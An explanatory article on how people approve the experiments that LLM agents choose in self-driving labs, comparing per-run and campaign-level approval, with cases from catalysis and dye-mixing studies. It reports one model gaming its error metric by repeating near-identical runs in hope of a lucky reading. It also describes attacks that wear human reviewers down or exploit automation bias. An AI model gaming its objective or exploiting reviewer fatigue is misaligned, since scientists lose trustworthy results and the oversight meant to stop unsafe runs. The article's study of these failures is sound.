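# Per-Experiment and Campaign-Level Approval When AI Agents Optimize Reactions and Assays

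## How an agent optimizes experiments in a loop, and what a person can approve

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, automated equipment runs it, instruments measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next experiment. Chemists use these laboratories to find good conditions for a reaction, and biologists use them to tune assays, which are tests that measure some property of a sample. For most of the field's history, a statistical algorithm chose the experiments. Since about 2023, researchers have also used agents built on large language models to choose them. These programs read the results so far, reason about them in text, run code, and send requests to the equipment.

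A laboratory that lets an agent choose experiments must still decide what a person approves. A run is one physical experiment or measurement at one fixed set of conditions, and a campaign is the whole series of runs towards one objective. Under per-experiment approval, a person must accept each proposed run before the equipment executes it. Under campaign-level approval, a person accepts a set of limits once, and the agent may then choose any run within them. These limits cover the objective, the method, the quantities, the number of runs and the search space, which is the set of all combinations of conditions the agent may choose from.

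### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical but typical case, a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction that gives off heat and can vary four things: the temperature (20 to 80 °C), the concentration of the starting material (0.1 to 1.0 moles per litre), the reagent loading (1 to 2 equivalents, or one to two molecules of reagent per molecule of starting material) and the reaction time (5 to 45 minutes). Each run takes an hour, including filling, analysis and cleaning. The chemist has enough material for 60 runs, which would take two and a half days with the equipment running through the night.

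In each turn of the loop, the optimizer, which is whatever proposes the next run, reads the results so far and proposes settings such as 55 °C, 0.4 moles per litre, 1.3 equivalents and 20 minutes. Software outside the agent checks the proposal against stated rules, such as the allowed range for each of the four settings and the stock left in the bottles. If the proposal passes, pumps fill the reactor, the reactor holds its temperature for 20 minutes, and an instrument measures how much product has formed. The agent then has to interpret the result, because a yield of 3% may mean poor conditions or a blocked pump, which call for different next steps. It adds the result to the record, and the optimizer proposes again. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formulates this cycle as a repeated choice from a feasible set that depends on the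 history, so what the agent may do at run 40 can differ from what it could do at run 4.

In an assay campaign, the runs usually occupy separate wells on one plate, often a 96-well plate, so the optimizer may choose a group of runs at once and receive their results together. The volumes are tiny and the heat released matters little. The more likely problems are a spoiled plate, a wasted sample or a misleading reading.

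*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, real version of such a plate campaign. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dye with water, always to a total of 250 microlitres, to try to match the light absorbance of a target mixture at three wavelengths. Each campaign took 48 runs and about four hours. In three of the six campaigns, a language model, Claude Opus 5, chose every mixture. It took 19 seconds on average to choose one, and the robot and plate reader took about four and a half minutes to prepare and measure it. Nobody approved individual mixtures, but the researchers had fixed the four liquids, the total volume, the target and the number of runs beforehand, which amounts to a set of campaign limits. They valued the task partly because a bad choice has no safety consequences.

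### Bayesian optimization, and where the language model sits

Ten settings for each of the chemist's four parameters would make 10,000 combinations, and 60 runs would cover only 0.6% of them. Bayesian optimization is the usual statistical method for choosing which ones to run. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. A surrogate model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the outcome of every untested combination and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the combination with the highest score becomes the next run. The score has to balance exploitation (testing near what already works) against exploration (testing where the model's predictions are uncertain).

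A common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a run should beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. If b is the best yield so far, μ the predicted yield and σ its uncertainty, then

EI = (μ − b) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − b) / σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative and density functions of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best yield so far is 62%. At one setting, close to earlier runs, the model predicts 64% give or take 1. At another, far from anything tried, it predicts 58% give or take 10. The first scores about 2.0 and the second about 2.3, so the method picks the setting where it expects a worse yield, because it knows less there.

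Bayesian optimization deliberately tries some conditions where existing results give the least guidance. This matters for approval because the uncertainty it weighs is about yield. Unless someone has added heat or pressure as a constraint, it scores conditions where both the yield and the temperature spike are unknown the same as conditions where only the yield is unknown.

A language model can replace this machinery or run it. Opus 5 replaced it in the dye campaigns. It was given the earlier mixtures and readings, could write and run Python code, and then named the next mixture. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an agent that turns a scientist's stated goal into a program, which runs the repetitive Bayesian loop with consistent settings. The agent returns when something needs interpretation or the campaign needs revising. In a five-day flow-chemistry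 campaign, this system raised a yield from 30% to 59% over 23 runs. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Meta that lies between these two, in which the agent gets a proposal from a Bayesian program before each run and may accept, refine or override it.

It is not yet clear which arrangement finds good conditions faster. In the dye task, the language model matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 runs. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 runs for the first two and never matched the third. However, each method had only one campaign per target, and the problem was easy. Möller and colleagues describe a harder catalysis campaign, with 25 variables and 160 runs, in which a language model kept to a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. They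 also cite an experiment in which shuffling the measured outcomes left the agents' performance essentially unchanged, which suggests that those agents relied on their training and hardly used the data. Reliance on training cannot fully explain the dye results, because Qin and colleagues hid the subject from the model and labelled the liquids only as x and the readings as y. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found on two benchmark problems that hybrids of language models and Bayesian optimization beat Bayesian optimization alone.

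When the labels are hidden and a model is given its liquids only as x₁ to x₄, it can't flag a mixture on chemical grounds. The people who set the limits or review the runs then have to supply all the chemical judgement.

### What a person can approve

A person could also be asked to approve several things between a single run and the whole campaign. The table describes each one for the heat-releasing reaction.

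| Unit of approval | What the chemist accepts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A run | 55 °C, 0.4 moles per litre, 1.3 equivalents, 20 minutes | Every later run |
| A batch | Six such settings together | What the optimizer will propose once it has the six results |
| A search space | The four ranges, plus any rule about combinations | Which 60 points the optimizer visits, and in what order |
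| A selection rule | Twelve random runs, then the highest expected improvement | The settings themselves, which depend on results nobody has yet |
| An objective | The highest yield, as the instrument measures it | What the optimizer sacrifices to raise that number |
| An amendment (a change to limits after their approval) | A new top temperature of 90 °C on the second day | How the new limit combines with the other three |

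Some optimizers suggest experiments in batches. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) reviews one of them, EDBO, an open-source tool for reaction development. A reviewer can compare the experiments within a batch, but the optimizer can't use any of the results until the whole batch is finished.

Someone who approves a search space should expect the agent to test its edges early. In all three of its dye campaigns, Opus 5 began with equal volumes of the four liquids, then tried 250 microlitres of each liquid alone, which are the four extreme points of the space. This is sensible with dye. For the heat-releasing reaction, one corner of the space is 80 °C, 1.0 mole per litre and 2 equivalents. Each value is within its approved range, but a separate calculation is needed to determine whether the reactor can remove the heat produced when they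 are combined.

A short, fixed selection rule such as "highest expected improvement" is easy to approve because a reviewer can read it and another person can replay it on the same data. When a language model picks the runs itself, there is no such rule, and the nearest equivalent is to approve a particular model with a particular prompt and set of tools. During the dye campaigns, Opus 5 fitted straight lines, power laws and several saturation curves, switched between them as readings came in, and never used the Bayesian software it had available, so no one could have written its procedure down beforehand. Brunzema and colleagues separate the step that proposes a run from the step that commits to it, which suggests a compromise in which runs that follow the Bayesian proposal go ahead and a person is asked only about the overrides.

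The objective needs careful review, though reviewers may pass over it quickly because it looks like the least risky item on the list. In the dye campaigns, the model was instructed to find the lowest recorded error. Once it had attributed the remaining error to measurement noise, it used many of its remaining runs to repeat nearly identical mixtures, since a lucky reading would lower the recorded error. The three wavelengths also described colour incompletely. For one target, the two optimizers ended with mixtures that had similar measured absorbance but looked different to the eye. A reviewer who approves runs one at a time could miss both problems, because neither is a fault in any single run.

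Amendments need attention because an agent may make them itself. Brunzema and colleagues' agent can tighten the search bounds, switch the acquisition function or turn an objective into a constraint during a campaign. Tighter bounds stay within what the reviewer accepted, but wider bounds do not, and a new objective changes what the agent is optimizing even if every setting stays within the old ranges.

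### Approval, checks, monitoring and stopping

Approval differs from other laboratory safeguards that people sometimes call human oversight or control. Approval means that something cannot start until a person agrees to it. On RoboChem-Flex, the flow-chemistry platform that Möller and colleagues used, a technician must certify that the vials are in the positions set in the software before any chemistry begins. A software check runs outside the agent and automatically refuses requests that break a stated rule. RoboChem-Flex, for example, rejects conditions that its current equipment can't deliver. Monitoring means watching a run that has already started. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system on a pipetting robot that detects missing pipette tips and wrong liquid levels. An emergency stop halts the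 work whatever anyone has approved. In the Toronto system presented in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), a researcher approves a measurement campaign once and can still stop it at any time.

Rule checks, human review, monitoring and stops don't substitute for each other very well. A check covers only the rules somebody thought to write, while a person can refuse a proposal that breaks none of them. Monitoring can detect a spill that no reviewer could have predicted from a list of settings. A stop can close the pumps, but it comes late for a reaction that gives off heat, because the reagent already in the reactor keeps reacting.

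### How approval enters the definition of autonomy

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a review of language-model agents in chemistry, make this distinction the basis of a scale. They grade a system by the outermost feedback loop its agent can reliably close without mandatory human intervention. An L1 agent assists, or follows a fixed workflow. An L2 agent revises its own candidates or plans in the light of computed evidence. At L3 the agent designs or adapts a physical experiment, executes it and uses what comes back. An L4 agent would choose and revise its own research questions, and the review found no system that does. As a formula, the level is

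L = 1 + C_comp + C_phys + C_sci,

where each C stands for one loop (computational, physical, scientific agenda) and equals 1 only if the agent completes that loop with no mandatory human gate inside it.

A mandatory gate is an intervention without which the ordinary workflow cannot continue. Required verification before execution counts, but human monitoring, later inspection, emergency stopping and setting initial constraints do not if the agent can proceed without them. Li and colleagues place AutoLabs at L2 because it writes and corrects procedures for laboratory hardware, but a person must verify them before the hardware runs them.

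If the chemist has to accept each of the 60 runs, the physical loop contains 60 gates and the system can be L2 at best. If the chemist instead accepts only the four ranges at the start, the same model and reactor can qualify for L3 without being any more capable, because the scale treats initial constraints as outside the loop. On this definition, "autonomous" describes partly what a system can do and partly what it is allowed to do without asking. A reader who doesn't know the unit of approval can't tell which of the two a claim of autonomy rests on.

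The levels are coarse, though. A system is at L2 whether a person approves ten batches of six runs or all 60 runs separately. For such cases, Li and colleagues propose a rate, the number of mandatory gates divided by the number of consequential decisions. If each choice of conditions counts as one decision, the rate is 1 when a person approves every run and about 0.17 when they approve the batches. The technician's certificate on RoboChem-Flex is harder to classify. It resembles a gate because chemistry can't begin without it, but it also resembles an initial constraint because it comes before the first run. Li and colleagues offer the scale as a working rubric for their survey and don't claim that the field has agreed on it.

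They also treat safety as a condition separate from the level, with a ceiling on the share of unsafe or invalid episodes. A system at L3 may be more or less dangerous than one at L2. But a laboratory that wants to report the higher level has a reason to drop its sign-offs that is unrelated to the risk of the runs.

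## What a reviewer can catch by approving each run

The argument for per-experiment approval makes four claims about the reviewer:

1. The reviewer sees the actual settings of a run, while someone approving a campaign sees only ranges.
2. The reviewer knows things that nobody has written into a software check.
3. The reviewer can judge the newest proposal against the newest results.
4. The reviewer can refuse a run before it wastes material or hurts someone.

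If these claims are true, a person who reviews every run will stop some bad ones that the campaign limits would allow. Much of the evidence comes from a campaign whose researchers do not mention anyone approving each run. The model's errors reached the robot, and the researchers later published a list of them.

### The Liverpool catalysis campaign

Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool ran the 25-variable campaign that Möller and colleagues cite, and described it in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to look for the mixture that gives off the most hydrogen under light. Each run was one 5-millilitre vial containing some of 13 liquids and 12 powders. The liquids included a dilute platinum solution, four suspensions of light-absorbing organic particles, and the surfactant SDS. A mobile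 robot took the vials, 16 at a time, through dispensing, lighting and analysis.

Yeow and colleagues set the limits for the campaign, including a maximum total volume, at most ten ingredients, and no acid and base in the same vial. Within those limits, software fetched each new batch from the model and added it to the robot's queue. They describe no step at which a person had to approve a batch.

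GPT-5.1 designed the first 23 batches. The researchers then gave this history to a team of four chemists and, separately, back to the model, and allowed each ten more batches, or 160 runs. The model made two attempts. In the first, the researchers had it redo the last four batches with a new prompt. In the second, people monitored the model and restarted batches when its analysis failed. Afterwards the researchers tested the best mixture from each arm 15 times.

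| Who chose the last 160 runs | Distinct mixtures tried | Hydrogen from the best one (µmol per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chemists | 88 | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first attempt, last four batches redone | 75 | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, second attempt, monitored | 64 | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' lead over the model's better attempt is a little under two standard errors, and each arm ran only once, so the ranking could change in a repeat. The chemists logged 34.65 person-hours of reading, thinking and discussion to design their ten batches. Designing runs probably takes longer than reviewing someone else's, so this figure is a poor guide to how long approval would take.

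### Settings, and the reasoning behind them

A reviewer of single runs sees much more than a reviewer of ranges. The Liverpool ranges allowed about 4 × 10³⁷ combinations before the rules on totals removed most of them, and nobody can picture what a set that large contains. A single run had about five ingredients. In batch 23, GPT-5.1 proposed four runs with 3 millilitres of ascorbic acid, an amount it had never used before, without giving an explicit reason. The limit was 5 millilitres, so a range check would not have flagged the amount, but a chemist reading the batch could have asked why it was chosen.

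Other errors don't show up in the settings. When the model calculated how much platinum to add before the first batch, it treated the whole mass of its platinum compound as platinum. Platinum makes up only about 40% of that compound, so the doses were too low. Yeow and colleagues class this as a major error, meaning that it affected later experiments. A reviewer who saw "0.5 mL platinum solution" would have had to read the model's working and redo the calculation to catch the mistake. Per-experiment approval therefore catches more if each request includes the agent's reasons and arithmetic, although reading those takes longer than reading five numbers.

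The settings a person approves may also differ from what goes into the vial. Yeow and colleagues compared the two across 912 runs. The liquid doses were accurate, with only 13 of 4,526 off by at least one full step of 0.25 millilitres. But 40 of the 143 powder doses, or 28%, were off by at least one full step of 0.2 milligrams. A reviewer who approved 0.4 milligrams of a powder might have got 0.6. Reviewing proposals can't catch these errors, so a person or an instrument has to weigh what the machine dispensed.

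### Knowledge that no check contains

People in a laboratory have information that never reaches the software. The Liverpool chemists saw physical changes in the mixtures that were missing from the model's data, which included only the amounts dispensed and the hydrogen measured. When they examined one mixture more closely, they found particles mostly around 40 nanometres across without SDS and around 8 micrometres across with it. They also based one hypothesis on their earlier work with a different light-absorbing material, for which cysteine plus a base had been a good combination.

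Some of what a reviewer knows could become a software check. In the Liverpool campaign, all 16 vials in batch 13 were identical to those in batch 12. The campaign file deliberately allowed repeats to measure noise, so a ban on them would have blocked useful runs. A person can easily tell three deliberate repeats from sixteen accidental ones. A rule against identical batches is also easy to write, but people tend to write such rules after seeing the problem.

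A project by Google and Molecule.one, a company with an automated chemistry laboratory, shows the risk of relying on the reviewer's knowledge. *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes how an AI system planned 384 runs for a new reaction and chemists adjusted the plan before robots carried it out. Nearly all the runs contained two incompatible ingredients, which neither the chemists nor the AI system noticed beforehand. The chemists identified the problem after the reaction had failed, and found that one run without the problem ingredient had worked. Once they replaced that ingredient and adjusted other conditions, 37 of the next 96 runs succeeded.

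These chemists reviewed a plan, and 384 separate reviews might not have caught the fault either. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing it. If every review were independent, the chance of missing it ten times in a row would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if the reviewer misses it because they don't know that the two ingredients are incompatible, they will miss it every time, and the chance after ten reviews is still 30%. Asking the same person again helps catch lapses of attention but does very little about gaps in knowledge, for which a second reviewer with a different background would help more.

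### Reading the latest results

A reviewer who reads the results adds most when the agent ignores them. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu ran the shuffling experiment that Möller and colleagues cite, using open-source models on genetic and molecular tasks. Those agents ignored their data, and with such agents the reviewer would be the only part of the loop responding to evidence.

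In Liverpool, GPT-5.1 did respond to evidence. The researchers asked it for 20 fresh versions of batch 1 and 20 of batch 24, which gave 320 proposals for each batch. Only 15 of the batch 1 proposals used the same family of ingredients as the chemists' best mixture (one of the organic light absorbers with ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS), compared with 200 of the batch 24 proposals, when the model had results from 23 batches.

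However, the model sometimes misinterpreted the results. The researchers had cut the lighting time from 60 minutes to 15 after batch 20. The best mixture had 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution under the longer lighting, but 1.25 millilitres worked better under the shorter lighting. After batch 29 of the first attempt, the model went back to 0.5. Yeow and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) and to a data-analysis tool that failed to run. A reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake with the recent results open, but not by only checking that 0.5 was within the allowed range.

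The reviewer also needs the raw results. The researchers cut the lighting time because the hydrogen detector had been saturating, so the strongest mixtures may have scored lower than they should have. The saturation showed up as a split peak in the detector's trace. People could look at the traces, but the model received only the area under each peak, which doesn't reveal a split. The first visible split was in sample 142, which falls in the ninth batch at 16 runs a batch, and the change came eleven batches later. Requiring approval for each batch might have made somebody look at the traces sooner, or it might have led to eleven approvals based on the same summary figures that the model received.

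Skilled chemists don't always want to decide run by run either. The Liverpool team designed its first six batches, 96 of its 160 runs, together before it had any results of its own. It tested most of those mixtures three times to separate real differences from noise, then planned the last four batches one at a time. This team found the best mixture, so good results don't seem to require a new decision after every run.

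In the Google project, the chemists could have had their warning after 16 of the 384 runs, about 4% of the total, if the robots had carried out those runs first and somebody had looked at the results. That benefit comes from waiting for results before continuing, and a laboratory can schedule such a pause without asking anyone to approve each run.

### Whether the refusal comes in time

Prior approval is better than later inspection only if the reviewer catches the error before the equipment starts. The Liverpool campaign doesn't establish that reviewers would. Most of the errors Yeow and colleagues list were in batches that the robot carried out, so whoever spotted those errors did not stop the batches. The list does show that people can find errors the model missed, and for several of these it is possible to work out what a reviewer would have needed to see beforehand.

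| Error by GPT-5.1 | What could have revealed it before the run | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 13 was identical to batch 12 | The two lists side by side | 16 |
| The first attempt went back to the old platinum volume after batch 29 | The results since the change in lighting | 64 |
| The same lapse in two of the four redone batches | The results since the change in lighting | 32 |
| After batch 15, the model treated half the usual dose of SDS as about equally good, although it nearly halved the output | The results for that dose | Up to 64 |
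| The model counted its platinum compound as pure platinum | The model's working | Potentially all 752 that it designed |

The duplicate batch and the lapses over platinum volume are the easiest errors to see, and together they affected 112 runs, or 15% of those the model designed. This figure probably overstates what prior approval would have saved, because some of the affected runs may still have been informative, and errors are easier to find in a log when the reader already knows how the campaign turned out.

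The monitored attempt comes closest to a real test of approving each run. People restarted four of its ten batches because the model's analysis had failed. A restart makes most sense before the robot fills the vials, which would make it a form of prior review, but the study's supplement doesn't give the timing. The attempt's best mixture was also weaker than those from the other two attempts, though one attempt of each kind is too few to conclude that monitoring hurt. The monitors didn't pass on what they had seen of the chemistry, and restarting a failed analysis contributes much less than an expert judgement about the next run.

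Other projects clearly have a person check the work before a run, including AutoLabs, which requires human verification. Its developers compared no human involvement, a non-expert and an expert on five tasks, from preparing calibration samples to a timed synthesis across several plates. They scored whether the procedure contained the right steps in the right order. These scores are useful for judging how people improve a written procedure, but less useful for judging whether an expert would spot a poor choice of conditions at run 40, because that depends on what happened in the previous 39 runs.

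In another project with Molecule.one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed research topics and Molecule.one's AI system, Maria, turned the chosen ideas into automated runs. OpenAI writes in *AI chemist improves reaction* that people selected the proposals to test and made limited corrections to the experimental plans. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told R&D World (*OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*) that people gave the final go-ahead and made minor corrections to procedures. This is better evidence that reviewers can catch problems in time, because people made corrections before the laboratory acted. However, Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds, so a single go-ahead probably covered many runs. Neither account describes the corrections, which may have prevented a dangerous mixture or only fixed a typing error.

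### Totals and trends that build up across runs

Even an attentive expert can approve 60 sensible runs and end up with a campaign they would have refused. Suppose the heat-releasing reaction from the previous section is run in a reactor that holds 10 millilitres, and the chemist has 300 millimoles of starting material, enough for 60 runs at an average of 0.5 moles per litre. Each run sends 60 millilitres of reaction mixture and rinsing solvent to a waste container that holds 2.5 litres.

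The optimizer starts at a concentration of 0.40 moles per litre and raises it by 0.01 each time because the yield keeps improving. The reviewer accepts any run that is inside the approved range and close to the last one that went well.

| Run | Concentration (moles per litre) | Starting material used so far (of 300 millimoles) | Waste so far (of 2.5 litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.06 |
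| 20 | 0.59 | 99 | 1.20 |
| 41 | 0.80 | 246 | 2.46 |
| 42 | 0.81 | 254 | 2.52 |
| 47 | 0.86 | 296 | 2.82 |
| 48 | 0.87 | 305 | 2.88 |

Run 42 overfills the waste container. If someone empties it in time, the campaign continues until run 48, which needs more starting material than is left. A reviewer can't see either problem in the settings of the run where it occurs, since run 42's settings are almost the same as run 41's.

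The trend is harder to notice than the totals. With enough starting material, run 60 would be at 0.99 moles per litre and would release about two and a half times as much heat as run 1, if the reaction went equally far. A chemist asked to approve a jump from 0.40 to 0.99 would want to calculate whether the reactor could handle the heat. In this campaign, the reviewer instead gets 59 proposals to raise the concentration by 0.01, each of which seems safer because the run just below it succeeded.

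Exposure adds up in the same way. Occupational limits for vapours are often averages over an eight-hour shift. If emptying the reactor exposes a technician to 60 parts per million for ten minutes, each run adds 1.25 parts per million to that average. With a limit of 5 parts per million, four runs in a shift are acceptable, but a fifth would exceed the limit whatever its settings.

The Liverpool chemists increased the amount of platinum solution in their later batches. Early batches mostly used 0.5 millilitres per vial, but they went up to 1.5 in batch 7, 2.25 in batch 8 and 2.5 in batch 9 to test whether more platinum would give more hydrogen. Their last batch of 16 vials needed 27.75 millilitres, compared with 8 at the original dose, so a 40-millilitre bottle could supply one such batch instead of five. The increase was harmless because the solution was so dilute that the whole batch contained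 only 0.2 milligrams of the platinum compound. With a toxic or scarce reagent, a person approving one vial at a time would have needed a running total of the amount used.

Repeats can use up a budget in the same gradual way. In its monitored attempt, GPT-5.1 tried 64 distinct mixtures in 160 runs, so at least 96 runs, or 60% of the budget, were repeats. The researchers had prompted it to include repeats, and any one of them is easy to defend, so a reviewer has to count them to see how much of the budget they took. Repeats made up 45% of the chemists' runs, so a high share doesn't prove a mistake, but it should be a deliberate choice.

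Software can add up waste, reagents, exposure and repeats more reliably than a person can, and it can show the totals beside each new proposal. To judge the trend, a reviewer needs to see the settings of run 1 as well as those of the previous run.

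## The time and attention that repeated approval takes

The reactor stands idle while a reviewer checks each proposal against the latest results, the running totals and the settings of run 1. For the chemist's campaign of 60 one-hour runs, ten minutes per review is a reasonable guess, a little less than the 13 person-minutes per run that the Liverpool chemists spent on design.

### Waiting for the reviewer

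Suppose the reviewer works eight hours a day, five days a week. With a ten-minute review before each one-hour run, a cycle takes 70 minutes. The seventh run of the day starts after seven hours and ten minutes, and an eighth would start 20 minutes after the reviewer had gone home. At seven runs a day, the campaign takes nine working days. Without the reviews, it takes 60 hours.

In general, if the reviewer is present for H minutes a day, a review takes r minutes and a run takes t minutes, the number of runs that can start in a day is

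n = 1 + ⌊(H − r) / (r + t)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula assumes that the day's last run can finish overnight without anyone present.

Reading takes ten hours in total and accounts for little of the delay. Most of the lost time is nights and a weekend, when no one is there to read the results of a finished run. With reviewers on duty day and night, the campaign would take 70 hours. Even if each review were cut to five minutes, which would allow eight runs a day, the campaign would still take eight working days.

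| Length of one run | Runs started per working day | 60 runs with a ten-minute review before each | 60 runs without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 32 | 2 working days | 5 hours |
| 1 hour | 7 | 9 working days | 2.5 days |
| 8 hours | 1 | 60 working days (12 weeks) | 20 days |
| 24 hours | 1 | 60 working days (12 weeks) | 60 days (8.6 weeks) |

The reviewer spends ten hours reading in every row, but the effect depends on how long each experiment takes. For the five-minute assays, the reading takes twice as long as the measurements, and the reviewer has only five minutes between requests, so they can't do much else. For the day-long reactions, a review adds ten minutes to 24 hours, and nearly all the delay comes from weekends. With weekend reviews, the campaign would take about 61 days, compared with 60 without any reviews. The eight-hour reaction loses more time because the reactor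 could complete three runs a day, but the reviewer approves only one.

Review can also save time by stopping runs that would have been wasted. If we count only the ten minutes of reading, reviewing one-hour runs saves at least as much time as it takes if it stops at least one run in six. For day-long runs, one in 144 is enough. Reviewing a five-minute assay always takes longer than the run it might prevent. This comparison leaves out errors that also spoil later runs, and it leaves out danger, which nobody should accept to save time.

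*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) includes errors of that second kind in its model of software agents that work through a sequence of steps. When a check reveals a fault, the user goes back to the last step they verified, looks for the first error, corrects it and waits while the agent redoes everything after it. If each step is right 95% of the time, the chance that ten steps in a row are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a long gap between checks risks a long repair. The model places checkpoints to minimize the expected total time spent on checks and repairs.

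In Zhou and colleagues' test with 48 people on three simulated tasks (filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game), checks at points selected using their model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. They did not test a check at every step, so the result supports some checking along the way, but not specifically approval of every experiment. They also assume in the model that one error makes every later step wrong. This can happen in a campaign if the optimizer builds on a misread result, but a single poor mixture usually uses up only one run.

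Waiting may change the chemistry too. If a reagent solution lost a hypothetical 2% of its strength each day, it would be about 5% weaker by the end of the 60-hour campaign. The reviewed campaign, if it starts on a Monday morning, ends on the Thursday of the following week, when the solution would be about 19% weaker. A run with a nominal 1.3 equivalents of reagent would then contain about 1.06, and the optimizer would model the lower yield as an effect of the settings. Using a stable reagent avoids the problem, as does making a fresh solution every few days, though that takes more preparation. The chemist should also leave the reactor empty until the approval arrives, so that no mixture starts reacting during the wait.

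### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to search less carefully for evidence against it. Either can lead a reviewer to approve a bad proposal, but fatigue grows with the number of requests, while automation bias can affect the first one. Sending fewer requests should therefore reduce fatigue but may not reduce the bias.

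*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity each named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. The paper also describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that could deliberately wear reviewers down, or show them harmless-looking summaries that they would accept out of automation bias.

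Even so, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works. They argue that this turns users into "OK-button machines". They compare it with the SSL warnings that browsers show when they can't verify a website's identity, and say users click through more than 90% of these without reading them.

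The 90% figure has a weaker basis than Wang and colleagues' wording suggests. They cite *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about the alarms in security operations centres, where staff watch networks for intrusions. It did not study browser users. In a 2009 laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues, 90% of participants did click through the warning on the way to their bank's website in two browsers, and 55% did so in a third. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, summarises that study and a later one, which concluded that the laboratory setting had inflated such rates.

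Akhawe and Felt then measured what people did at home and at work, across 25 million warnings in May and June 2013. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, 33.0% of Firefox's, and between 9% and 23% of the two browsers' malware and phishing warnings. So people do heed many warnings, and the rate varies widely with the warning's type and design. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas many SSL warnings came from harmless faults such as a badly configured server. A request to approve another ordinary run resembles an SSL warning, because the reviewer learns that the answer is nearly always yes.

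### How often people stop a bad request

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading, because a careful reviewer would also accept 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. To test whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to slip in a request that they should refuse.

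Anthropic tested how 1,053 paid testers responded to approval prompts, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

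Anthropic had a stake in the result of that comparison, and the testers were not risking their own projects. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. But the early figure matters more than the decline. The testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands before fatigue had much time to build up, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers.

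Two other experiments found higher blocking rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. The three experiments suggest that a person who approves every step may stop from a seventh to more than half of the bad requests, depending on who they are and what they see.

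Repeated approval prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A laboratory reviewer with 32 assay requests a day might take a similar shortcut by approving a screen of proposals at once, and the campaign record would still list a signature for every run.

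That record can mislead the people who set the next campaign's limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Fifty-nine approvals in a row are therefore poor evidence that the limits were sensible or that the laboratory could safely widen them.

### How far this applies to chemistry

None of these experiments had chemists review proposed reactions, and the most obvious difference between software prompts and chemistry proposals is their pace. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds per action, and Hossain and colleagues recorded median decision times between 16 and 39 seconds. The chemist with one-hour runs gets seven requests a day, over an hour apart, and reaches the fiftieth on the eighth working day. With nights of sleep in between, the decline Anthropic measured within a single session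 may not appear at all. It is more relevant to the five-minute assays, where the fiftieth request comes on the second day.

Chemists should also be better reviewers than paid testers in a test environment, because they know the reaction, will have to clean the reactor, and may be standing next to it.

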